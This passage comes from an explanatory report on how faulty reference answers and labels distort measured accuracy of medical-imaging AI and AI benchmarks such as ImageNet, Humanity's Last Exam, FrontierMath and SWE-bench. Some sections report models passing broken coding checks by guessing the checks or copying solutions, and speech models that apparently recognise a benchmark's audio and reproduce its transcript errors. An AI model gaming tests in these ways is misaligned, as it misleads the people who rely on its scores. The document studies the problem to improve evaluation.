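The final model's weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.84 against the consensus. The three ophthalmologists scored between 0.80 and 0.84, and the retina specialists between 0.80 and 0.91. The ophthalmologists are the fairer comparison, because the specialists had helped to set the consensus. Krause and colleagues claim only that the model was about equal to individual doctors. For moderate or worse disease, the model had 97.1% sensitivity and 92.3% specificity, while each ophthalmologist had about 75% sensitivity and above 97% specificity. The model found more disease but also raised more false alarms,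 because its developers had set it up for screening.

### Mammograms and later cancers

Breast cancer screening offers a stronger reference because doctors take a biopsy when a mammogram (a breast X-ray) looks suspicious enough, and cancers they miss often become apparent later. In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (2020), Google researchers used biopsies and follow-up as the reference and claimed that their system could surpass human experts. They compared it with the radiologists who originally read the 25,856 British and 3,097 American mammograms, according to TRT World's *Study finds Google AI system could improve breast cancer detection*.

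In the US, the system reduced false alarms by 5.7 percentage points and missed cancers by 9.4. In Britain, the reductions were 1.2 and 2.7 points. Part of the difference probably comes from the human baseline, since one radiologist reads each mammogram in the US, while in Britain two do and a third settles disagreements. The American collection also contained unusually many cancers. In a separate test, the system outperformed six radiologists.

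Connie Lehman, a breast-imaging specialist at Harvard who commented on the study, said developers had trained older programs to mark what radiologists can see. Systems that learn from patients' outcomes might pick up signs that people can't perceive. Scoring systems against outcomes can also reward this ability. In Manheim's thought experiment, the AI's finding would count as correct once the cancer appeared.

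*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the German screening programme found only about 70% of breast cancers between 2011 and 2016, even though two radiologists read every mammogram. If the two radiologists' decisions had served as the reference, the women with the other 30% of cancers would have counted as healthy.

But later cancers are an imperfect reference too. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after a mammogram that led to no diagnosis. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs in 37 cases (31.1%) and none in the other 82. Some of those 82 cancers may have been too small to see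 or not yet present. Counting them all as mistakes would make both radiologists and AI look worse than they are.

Running an AI on old mammograms creates the opposite problem. Doctors normally took biopsies only from women the original radiologists had recalled. If the AI correctly flags a slow-growing cancer in a woman they had cleared, and nobody finds it during the follow-up, the study counts the flag as a false alarm. The reference includes the cancers the radiologists caught but only some of those they missed, which gives the radiologists an advantage.

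### Recent claims

The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, *ESR Essentials* (2025), describe a commercial system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists on nine collections of mammograms from reader studies, in which doctors interpret a prepared set of images for research. The recommendations also cite a review of 16 studies that found an average AUC of 0.87 for AI and 0.81 for radiologists in reader studies of ordinary mammograms. However, AI was only about equal to radiologists when compared with the decisions they had made in routine screening.

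The two comparisons probably err in different directions, with reader studies underrating radiologists and the comparison with routine screening overrating them. In a reader study, doctors know that no patient depends on their answer, and they may see far more cancers than usual or lack the earlier images they would normally consult. In the comparison with routine screening, the radiologists benefit from having decided who got a biopsy. The results support the claim that AI beats the average radiologist in reader studies, but they don't establish that it does so in practice.

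*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) shows how the choice of cancers can affect measured progress. The older version of a commercial system gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version did so for 93.5%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. The newer version therefore improved only on cancers that radiologists could already find. A test containing only those cancers would not have shown that the improvement was limited to them.

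The newer version's AUC was 0.928, and three other systems had scored between 0.921 and 0.928 on Norwegian screening data. The paper suggests that AI working alone may have reached a plateau. If many interval cancers leave no trace on the earlier mammogram, no system could score much higher. The systems could also score similarly because they share weaknesses.

*What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports that a system for reading prostate MRI scans achieved an AUC of 0.89 in external validation, on data not used to develop it. How well such a figure measures accuracy depends on whether men whose scans looked clear had biopsies or long follow-up. Without either, a cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed would count as a correct all-clear.

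### A trial with more than 100,000 women

The Swedish trial *Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence* (MASAI) avoided some of these problems by randomly assigning women to one of two ways of reading mammograms. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published its main result in *The Lancet*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had standard double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

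| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had left open whether the extra detection was due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) gives the interim detection rates as 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, with a p-value of 0.052.

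The trial's main purpose was to check that interval cancers did not become much more common when radiologists did less reading. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance that an increase of up to 20% would be acceptable, and the upper end of the confidence interval is just below that limit. The result doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, since the confidence interval includes both a substantial reduction and a small increase. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), but Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports that Gommers and colleagues state that the trial was too small to show superiority.

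The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it depends on a reference that the screening itself helped to create, because Gommers and colleagues could count only cancers that doctors had diagnosed. The published rates imply about 340 screen-detected cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other. Adding the interval cancers gives totals of about 420 and 355. The women were randomly assigned, so the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. The gap of 65 is more than twice its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

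Some of the missing 65 cancers were probably present but undiagnosed in the women who had standard screening. If all 65 were, double reading found only about 63% of the cancers instead of 73.8%, and the published figures understate how many more cancers AI-supported reading finds. But some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Finding such cancers, called *overdiagnosis*, raises sensitivity without helping anyone.

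*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, argues that the extra detection suggests a real benefit, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Earlier detection should produce this pattern, though some small invasive cancers also grow very slowly. Later screening rounds could help settle the question. The number of cancers found in the AI group should fall more in the next round if AI had found cancers early than if it had mainly found harmless ones that would otherwise have stayed hidden. MASAI covered only one round, with one AI program and one make of mammography equipment.

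A randomised trial doesn't need the right answer for every mammogram. Cancers that were invisible at screening, or that began afterwards, should be about equally common in both groups, so they don't bias a comparison of interval cancer rates. But at least one radiologist read each mammogram in MASAI, so the trial shows how well radiologists work with this program's help, not whether the program alone is more accurate than a radiologist. It also can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images.

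### One hospital and five tools

Most hospitals have to judge an AI tool without a trial of this size. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, spent 11 months in 2019 observing how the radiology department of a large US hospital evaluated AI tools. The managers, themselves radiologists, chose five tools with impressive published scores and tried them on the hospital's own images. The scores in the table are AUCs or similar measures, on which 1 is perfect.

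| Tool | Published score | Reference behind the score | Reference in the hospital's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79–0.91 | One of four experts, checked by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Sorting chest X-rays by urgency | 0.85–0.97 | Four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists |
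| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy | Mostly one radiologist |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Tissue examination or diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist |

All five tools did worse than the managers had expected. One manager called the brain tumour tool's outlines "atrocious". The managers then checked their own expert's outline and found faults in that too. They discovered that each of them would have drawn the tumour differently and that their field had several standards for outlining tumours. For bone age, they had no external test to show which radiologist was right.

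They also noticed that the doctors who labelled images for the mammogram tool's evaluation had not looked at patients' earlier scans. The developers had wanted people and the AI to have the same information, which is fair in one sense, but it meant that the human baseline came from doctors who were not allowed to work properly. Radiologists routinely compare old and new images, and the managers considered it malpractice not to.

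Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that developers and buyers put too much trust in labels that record experts' uncertain opinions. This criticism applies directly to panels like CheXNet's. The four radiologists behind the chest tool's score had 4, 7, 25 and 28 years of experience, the same as CheXNet's four. The criticism applies less well to the published scores of the two breast tools, which were based on biopsies or follow-up. The hospital judged those two tools against a weaker reference, so their disappointing results may have been partly due to the radiologist's mistakes.

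The hospital went ahead with the brain, bone-age and chest tools, although their published scores rested only on experts' opinions. The managers thought their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost anything would improve on it. They could tolerate some false alarms from the chest tool because it would only change the order in which radiologists read the X-rays. They were still undecided about the two breast tools. The mammogram tool had been wrong in many cases and the radiologist in many others. One manager pointed out that it would take at least a year of follow-up to learn which all-clears were mistakes.

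## Do harder tests restore room to measure progress?

When most systems score near the top of a test, researchers call it *saturated* and usually replace it with a harder one. A quick way to build a hard test is to try a large pool of questions on current systems and keep only those they fail. This method selects hard questions, but it can also keep questions whose reference answers are wrong, because a system that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

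In the test of 100 photographs, five wolves are labelled "dog". A system that recognises the wolves but misidentifies ten of the other animals is marked wrong on 15 photographs. In a new test made from those 15, a third of the labels are wrong, compared with 5% in the old one. A better system would make this share higher. If it recognised every animal, it would be marked wrong only on the five wolves, and every label in a test built from its failures would be wrong.

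### Photographs that every classifier gets wrong

Guo measured this effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, using ReImageNet to tell which original labels are wrong. He ran 103 public classifiers on the photographs and simulated hundreds of *failure screens*, filters that keep a photograph only if certain classifiers fail to predict its original label. The share of wrong labels among the photographs that a screen keeps is

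θ = πc/f

Here π is the share of all photographs that are wrongly labelled, c is the share of wrongly labelled photographs that the screen keeps, and f is the share of all photographs that it keeps. The wrongly labelled photographs it keeps make up πc of the whole set, and so πc/f of the photographs kept. A screen therefore raises the error rate whenever c is larger than f.

The strictest screen kept a photograph only if all 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels got it wrong. It kept 1,892 photographs, or 3.8% of the set. Of the kept photographs that ReImageNet's annotators were sure about, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all photographs. Solving the formula for c gives 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111, so the screen kept about 21% of the wrongly labelled photographs. For correctly labelled ones, the same calculation gives 0.39 × 0.038 / 0.889, or 1.7%. The screen was thus more than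 twelve times as likely to keep a mislabelled photograph as a correctly labelled one.

Many of the other surviving images were not useful either, because about 26% had a valid label but showed several objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier could name, which are the images a hard test is meant to collect.

Milder screens leave a smaller share of wrong labels. A screen that kept only the photographs a single ResNet-50 failed on retained about a quarter of them, and 28% of those had wrong labels. Each time the number of photographs kept halved, the share with wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4. This rule predicted the share for screens built from other kinds of classifier to within 2.4 percentage points on average, but those screens were all applied to the same photographs. On ImageNet-V2, it predicted 46% wrong labels for the strictest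 screen, while people who had relabelled that collection put the share at 67%. Guo has not yet released his code or data, so others can't check the counts.

Published tests show the effect too. ImageNet-Hard was built from pictures that CLIP, an OpenAI model, could not classify in any of 324 zoomed and shifted versions. Its builders removed 2,280 pictures with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. About half of the pictures come from ImageNet. Of those that Guo could check against ReImageNet's labels, 32% have no correct label in ImageNet-Hard.

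Correcting those answers raised the best classifier's score only from 64.3% to 65.3% on the pictures that do contain an ImageNet class. The classifier gained credit for 26% of the answers previously marked wrong but lost it for 13% of those previously marked right, where both it and the reference had named something that wasn't in the picture. The scoring errors for and against it nearly cancelled out, as they did for EVA-02 on the original ImageNet.

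ImageNet-A is a counterexample. Its builders collected web pictures that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong, then had people keep those that clearly showed a single object. A volunteer checked 200 of them for Guo without seeing any model's predictions. Of the 140 labels the volunteer could judge, 10% were wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. The sample is small, and if all 60 undecided labels were wrong, the error rate across the 200 would be 37%, so the result shows only that wrong labels were not measurably more common.

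The people who selected ImageNet-A's final pictures probably removed most of the label errors, although the web pictures may also have had fewer to begin with. The screen alone does not seem to explain the clean labels. When Guo applied a similar screen to ImageNet's own photographs of the same 200 classes, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24.1%. His rule predicted a much higher share, 60%, but the classifiers could choose among only 200 classes, which kept the share down.

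Checking the photographs left after screening is therefore a possible remedy. Guo kept only those that show just the labelled class according to both ReImageNet and ReaL, and tested 36 classifiers that had not been used in the screening. These classifiers average 79% accuracy on all validation photographs.

| Classifiers that had to fail | Photographs kept | Wrong labels | Accuracy on those kept | Photographs confirmed | Accuracy on those confirmed |
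|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 40 of 66 | 7,303 | 38% | 28% | 694 | 50% |
| At least 50 of 66 | 5,735 | 42% | 22% | 444 | 44% |
| All 66 | 1,892 | 61% | 7% | 41 | 25% |

The confirmed photographs are still much harder than average, so a screened test can restore room to measure progress. But few photographs remain, so scores are less precise. By Miller's formula, the standard error is 2.4 points for a score of 44% on 444 photographs, while for a score of 25% on 41 photographs the standard error is nearly 7 points. Anyone building a hard, precise test needs to start with many more candidates than the finished test will contain.

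### Humanity's Last Exam

Tests for language models have used the same kind of screen. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-level academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, created it with nearly 1,000 contributors. According to their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), contributors first tried each question on several leading models. A question went to human reviewers only if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

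A question with a wrong reference answer passes such a check easily. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong reference answers and the models never gave the same wrong answers, all 3,500 would pass and make up 27% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. The reviewers would have to find them, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

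That article reports an audit by FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientists. Using human reviewers and an AI system, FutureHouse found that published research contradicted about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers or showed them to be misleading. It then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. The 29% is not an error rate for the whole test, because these subjects make up less than a fifth of HLE, and published papers can also be wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), an earlier version of HLE's own paper, reports that experts disagreed with the reference answers at a rate of 15.4% overall and 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Counting a question as disputed when a single reviewer dissents gives 25%, so part of the gap between the audits may come from how they counted disagreement.

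The broadest correction so far comes from Alibaba, which develops the Qwen language models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts examine all 2,500 questions, with language models supplying answers for comparison. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the written explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, so the 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers.

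Model scores give a better idea of how many of the revisions mattered. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision, and separately on the subset whose wording or answer had changed.

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
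| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.2 gained about 10 points overall and 38 on the changed questions, so those must make up roughly 26% of the set. Most of the other models' results imply the same share. GPT-5.2 therefore scored about 40% on the unchanged questions, and 14% on the changed ones before correction and 52% after. Once corrected, these questions were no harder for it than the others. Faulty wording or reference answers had made them look exceptionally difficult.

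As with ReImageNet, the gains may be somewhat overstated because the experts saw models' answers while they worked. There is no sign that the revision favoured Alibaba's own model, which gained 8.2 points overall, about as much as Gemini 3 Pro.

Some of the corrections are also debatable. One question is about a technique in which a small language model proposes words and a larger one accepts or rejects them. The question is how often the proposals are accepted if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was almost always, because computer chips round numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is right in theory. But an engineer who had run the program could defend the original answer, so the question was arguably ambiguous.

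### FrontierMath

Failure screens are one source of errors in hard tests, and the difficulty of checking answers can be another. FrontierMath's problems typically take a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so checking an answer is slow too. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, but in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them.

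Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath on 12 June, after a human review. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five. In Tier 4, the research-level problems, it corrected 12 and removed seven, leaving 43. The review covered the whole test, not just failed items, so the 42% applies to FrontierMath as a whole. Epoch AI was checking its own work and had little to gain from exaggerating its errors.

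Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) states that the new version shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical abilities, though correcting a reference can raise a score without any change in the model. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly similar. To measure progress, researchers need to compare old and new models on the same version, so Epoch AI has rescored a selection of earlier models. The scores of the student teams and o4-mini described earlier predate the correction.

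The correction greatly changed what Tier 4 could measure. If correct answers to all 19 faulty problems would have been marked wrong, the noise ceiling on the original 50 was 62%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected tier in September 2026, which matches 40 correct answers on the 41 problems Epoch AI keeps private. Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

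Correcting the reference restored a lot of room to measure progress, but one model used it up in about three months. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it, which gives outsiders a reason to be more cautious about its models' scores than about other developers'. Still, reference errors can no longer be lowering Astra's score on these problems by much, since hardly any of its answers are marked wrong.

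### Tests that reject working programs

The SWE-bench family of programming tests grades solutions with automatic checks. A model receives the code for real software and a description of a fault or missing feature, and has to change the code to address it. It gets a point if the changed program passes checks that the software's developers wrote for their own solution. The model can't see these checks, and they may reject a good solution that differs from the developers' or accept one that doesn't work.

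The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many such faults. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its tasks, three per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, the best score on it had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the test were limiting scores, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

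OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks reviewed. In 35.5% of the tasks, the checks required a particular way of writing the solution. One looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the checks tested for features the description had not asked for.

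The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which were selected because o3 often failed them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark. If those 82 were impossible and the 362 unaudited tasks were all sound, the noise ceiling would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score. Overly strict checks should be rare among the 362, because o3 passed those tasks consistently, but overly lenient checks could be common there, and the audit would have missed them.

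OpenAI could have estimated the overall error rate by also having the engineers review a random sample of the other tasks. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) took this approach to audit a test in which programs translate questions into database queries. Two experts independently examined every reference query that an earlier check had flagged, along with samples from two other groups, and a third review settled their disagreements. After weighting the three groups by size, the audit estimated that 17.5% of the 508 questions had faulty references, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.2% to 22.8%.

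Despite the faults in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the checks required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI concluded that models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. OpenAI has an interest in finding fault with the test, since that also excuses its models' failures, but the examples of its own model's inside knowledge count against the company.

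OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also presents the switch as a way to get a clearer signal when models approach the ceiling of older tests. The best score on the new test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automatic filter first flagged 286 of the test's 731 tasks. AI agents examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the test. Software engineers, five to each task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the whole test is broken assumes that the 445 tasks the filter did not flag are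 sound.

These figures are hard to reconcile with a best score of 80.3% unless models pass many broken tasks. By the engineers' count, a system that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score 65.9%. To reach 80.3%, a model must have passed at least 42% of the broken tasks, or 28% by the agents' lower count. Some broken tasks have checks so weak that an incomplete solution passes, and the engineers called this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. A model that passed all of those would still need to pass other broken tasks to reach 80.3%, by guessing what the checks required or by finding the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the software's version history.

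An outside programmer had warned against SWE-bench Pro the day after OpenAI recommended it. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from the language model Claude. In one task, the checks came from a version of the software in which the operator "is not one of" wrongly did the same as "is one of", so a model that wrote the operator correctly would fail.

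Overly lenient checks were the most common fault in that random sample, but OpenAI's engineers listed them as the main fault in only slightly more than a quarter of the broken tasks. The difference may be due to how the tasks were chosen. OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of models' failed attempts, which reveal checks that are too strict. Tasks with lenient checks produce fewer failures, so the filter may have missed many of them, and the true share of broken tasks could be well above 30%.

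## When does a rising score stop meaning a better system?

Models have almost certainly become better programmers, but some of the steep rise in scores on SWE-bench Pro may have come from guessing or copying what faulty checks required. To check such a gain, researchers can collect fresh test data and see whether the improvement carries over, or they can count how often the system gives the same wrong answer as the reference on items where the reference is wrong.

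These checks catch different problems. A system that has memorised the answers for 100 photographs will do badly on 100 new ones. But if the worker who labelled the first set also labels the new one and still calls wolves dogs, a system that has learned to make the same mistake will score just as well as before.

### New photographs for ImageNet

By 2019, developers had been tuning image classifiers on the same ImageNet validation photographs for almost ten years and keeping whatever raised the score. Some of their gains might have applied only to those photographs. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from about the same years, gave online workers nearly the same instructions as before, and selected 10,000 photographs. Shankar and colleagues later used this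 test set, called ImageNet-V2, to compare people with machines.

Every model scored lower on the new photographs, usually by 11 to 14 points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that led another by 10 points on the old photographs led it by about 11 on the new ones. If developers had increasingly fitted their models to the old photographs, the newest models should have lost the most, and the slope of the line relating new scores to old would be below 1. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt CIFAR-10, where the slope was 1.69. They conclude that the new photographs were slightly harder and that the gains were real despite years of reusing the tests. They can't rule out that overfitting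 lowered every model's score on the new photographs by the same number of points, since that would change neither the models' order nor the slope.

The size of the drop depended heavily on the choice of photographs. At least ten workers had judged each one, and the main version of the new test matched the original in how often workers accepted the label. On another version, made only from the photographs with the highest acceptance rates, the models scored about two points higher than on the original test. Scores on the two versions differed by 14 points, although both contained correctly labelled photographs from the same source.

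*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matching itself had made the new test harder. The paper compares this to matching ordinary coins with coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the ordinary ones that landed heads each time, the two groups have identical records. On the next ten flips, the ordinary coins will land heads only about half the time.

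Something similar happened with the photographs. The originals had already passed a screening for clear labels, while the new candidates came straight from Flickr. A new photograph that seven or eight of ten workers accepted was therefore more likely than an original with the same score to have reached it by luck. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each photograph, the average acceptance rate was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the new photographs.

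Correcting for this reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 3.6 (±1.5), and the slope became 1.01 (±0.09). Newer models' gains on the old photographs therefore carried over to the new ones about one for one, though the models may not have gained more on the new photographs than on the old. The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting, changes in workers' standards over the years, or other differences between the photographs.

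This seems to conflict with Beyer and colleagues' finding that, among stronger models, each point gained on the original labels corresponded to only about half a point on new labels. But ImageNet-V2 pairs new photographs with labels made in the old way. Recht and colleagues removed incorrect images by hand, yet each photograph still had only one label, even if it showed several objects. A model that had learned which object ImageNet's labels tend to name would therefore score higher on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. Beyer and colleagues also included later models, which may have learned more of these labeling patterns.

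### Fresh tests for speech and language models

Other replications also suggest that rankings change less than scores. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a study of Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction contests, in which rankings on the public test data closely matched those on data that entrants had not seen. *YourBench* (2025) used machine-generated questions to rebuild seven subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Eight language models scored lower on the new questions, but their average scores ranked them in the same order. Across the 56 combinations of model and subject, the rank correlation was only 0.30, so a model's result in a single subject may not be very informative.

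A stable ranking doesn't prove that the whole gain is real. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) tested speech recognisers after further training on recordings in a particular language. For Finnish, Gujarati, Lingala and Shona, it also tested them on a separate collection with different texts, speakers and microphones. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both collections (a rank correlation of 0.94), but the median model kept only 79% of its gain on the second. About a fifth of the typical improvement was therefore specific to the collection that supplied the training recordings.

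Testing on new recordings is also not enough if the speakers read sentences from the training data. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned recogniser got 4.89% of characters wrong on sentences from its training data and 8.32% on new ones, even when the recordings were matched for length. The training sentences were not inherently easier, since the model did worse on them than on the new ones before fine-tuning.

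Programming tests are harder to replicate because each task takes so much work to write. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeats an experiment that changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the programming test DeepSWE. According to Epoch AI, people wrote the original tasks from scratch and never added them to the public software, so models are less likely to have seen the solutions. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the altered ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

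The paper suggests that the models may have overfitted to the familiar tasks. The drop alone is weak evidence of this because the altered tasks may be harder, a problem ImageNet-V2 illustrates. The change in Kimi's lead, from 8.0 to 5.5 points, is more relevant but too small to be conclusive with 89 tasks. Giving both versions to programmers who had seen neither would show how much harder the altered tasks are.

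### Speech recognisers that repeat wrong transcripts

Published accuracies gave only a range for how many wrong ImageNet labels EVA-02 had repeated. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) counted repeated errors directly for speech recognition. They tested 11 openly available models on VoxPopuli, a set of parliamentary speeches whose transcripts Artificial Analysis has corrected. The researchers work at Hume AI, which sells speech models, but all 11 models came from other developers.

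To find errors in the reference transcripts, Lebryk and colleagues used four of the models as a panel. They counted an error wherever all four models wrote the same words and these differed from the reference. In one example, the speaker says "in a role" and the reference has "in a position". They found 1,113 such errors in 745 clips, affecting about 3% of the words in the reference. When they tested a member of the panel, they relied only on the other three.

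The six models with the lowest WERs (5.4% to 5.8%) repeated 18–30% of these errors. Every model with a WER of 6.5% or more repeated 10% or less. The table also shows how often the models repeated errors when the researchers appended eight seconds of unrelated conversation to each clip, and in a new set of European Parliament recordings from June 2026.

| Model | Errors repeated, original clips | With conversation appended | In the 2026 recordings |
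|---|---|---|---|
| **WER of 5.4–5.8%** | | | |
| Cohere-Transcribe | 30% | 6% | 12% |
| Canary-Qwen | 23% | 5% | 15% |
| Granite-Speech | 21% | 20% | 12% |
| Higgs-Audio | 21% | 3% | 17% |
| Phi-4 | 19% | 5% | 19% |
| Parakeet-TDT | 18% | 6% | 12% |
| **WER of 6.5% or more** | | | |
| Qwen3-ASR | 9% | 4% | 9% |
| Moonshine | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| Voxtral | 4% | 3% | 13% |
| Kimi-Audio | 3% | 4% | 14% |
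| Whisper | 2% | 2% | 7% |

The leading models seem to recognise the sound of the benchmark and write what its transcripts would contain. Adding conversation to the end of a clip removed most of the repeated errors in five of the six models, even though the earlier speech was unchanged. Adding another VoxPopuli recording instead made no difference. The models also tended to repeat fewer errors when a generic computer voice read the same sentences, but not when the voice imitated a speaker from the test.

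The clearest case is the phrase "Thank you, Mr President". Many speakers open with it, but VoxPopuli's transcripts systematically leave it out. When given the whole clip, five of the six leading models never wrote the phrase, and the sixth wrote it 6% of the time. The five models outside this leading group wrote it at least 89% of the time. When Lebryk and colleagues cut the clips down to just the phrase, the six leading models wrote it in 67–100% of cases, so they could usually recognize it.

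They also looked for a pattern of activity that VoxPopuli recordings trigger inside the models. In four of the six leading models, subtracting this pattern from one layer made the model repeat fewer of the errors in the original transcripts. The WER then fell by 25–40% against the corrected transcripts but rose against the original ones, so these models scored worse on the original benchmark despite being more accurate, like the system that switches from "dog" to "wolf".

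The 2026 recordings combine both kinds of check, because all the models had finished training before June and the new transcripts contain similar errors. The six leading models repeated an average of 22% of the transcript errors for the old recordings and 15% for the new ones. The other five went from 5% to 11%, so the gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to about four. The 11% shows that a model can match a wrong transcript without having seen it. The model may leave out the same word as the transcriber when tidying a sentence, or the panel may have flagged a correct transcription as an error.

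### Silenced numbers and switched spellings

In a second probe, Lebryk and colleagues deliberately created errors by silencing a number in a recording, such as "50" in "we also had 50 international US experts", and checked whether the model still wrote it. A model that relies on the audio should rarely produce the right number.

This evidence is weaker. Cohere-Transcribe recovered 18.5% of the silenced numbers in VoxPopuli but only 7.4% in the 2026 recordings. For the other five leading models, the two rates differed by at most about three percentage points, and two of them did slightly better on the new recordings. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, the top models recovered about 40%, but they may have been able to infer the numbers from the rest of the sentence when it came from a well-known book.

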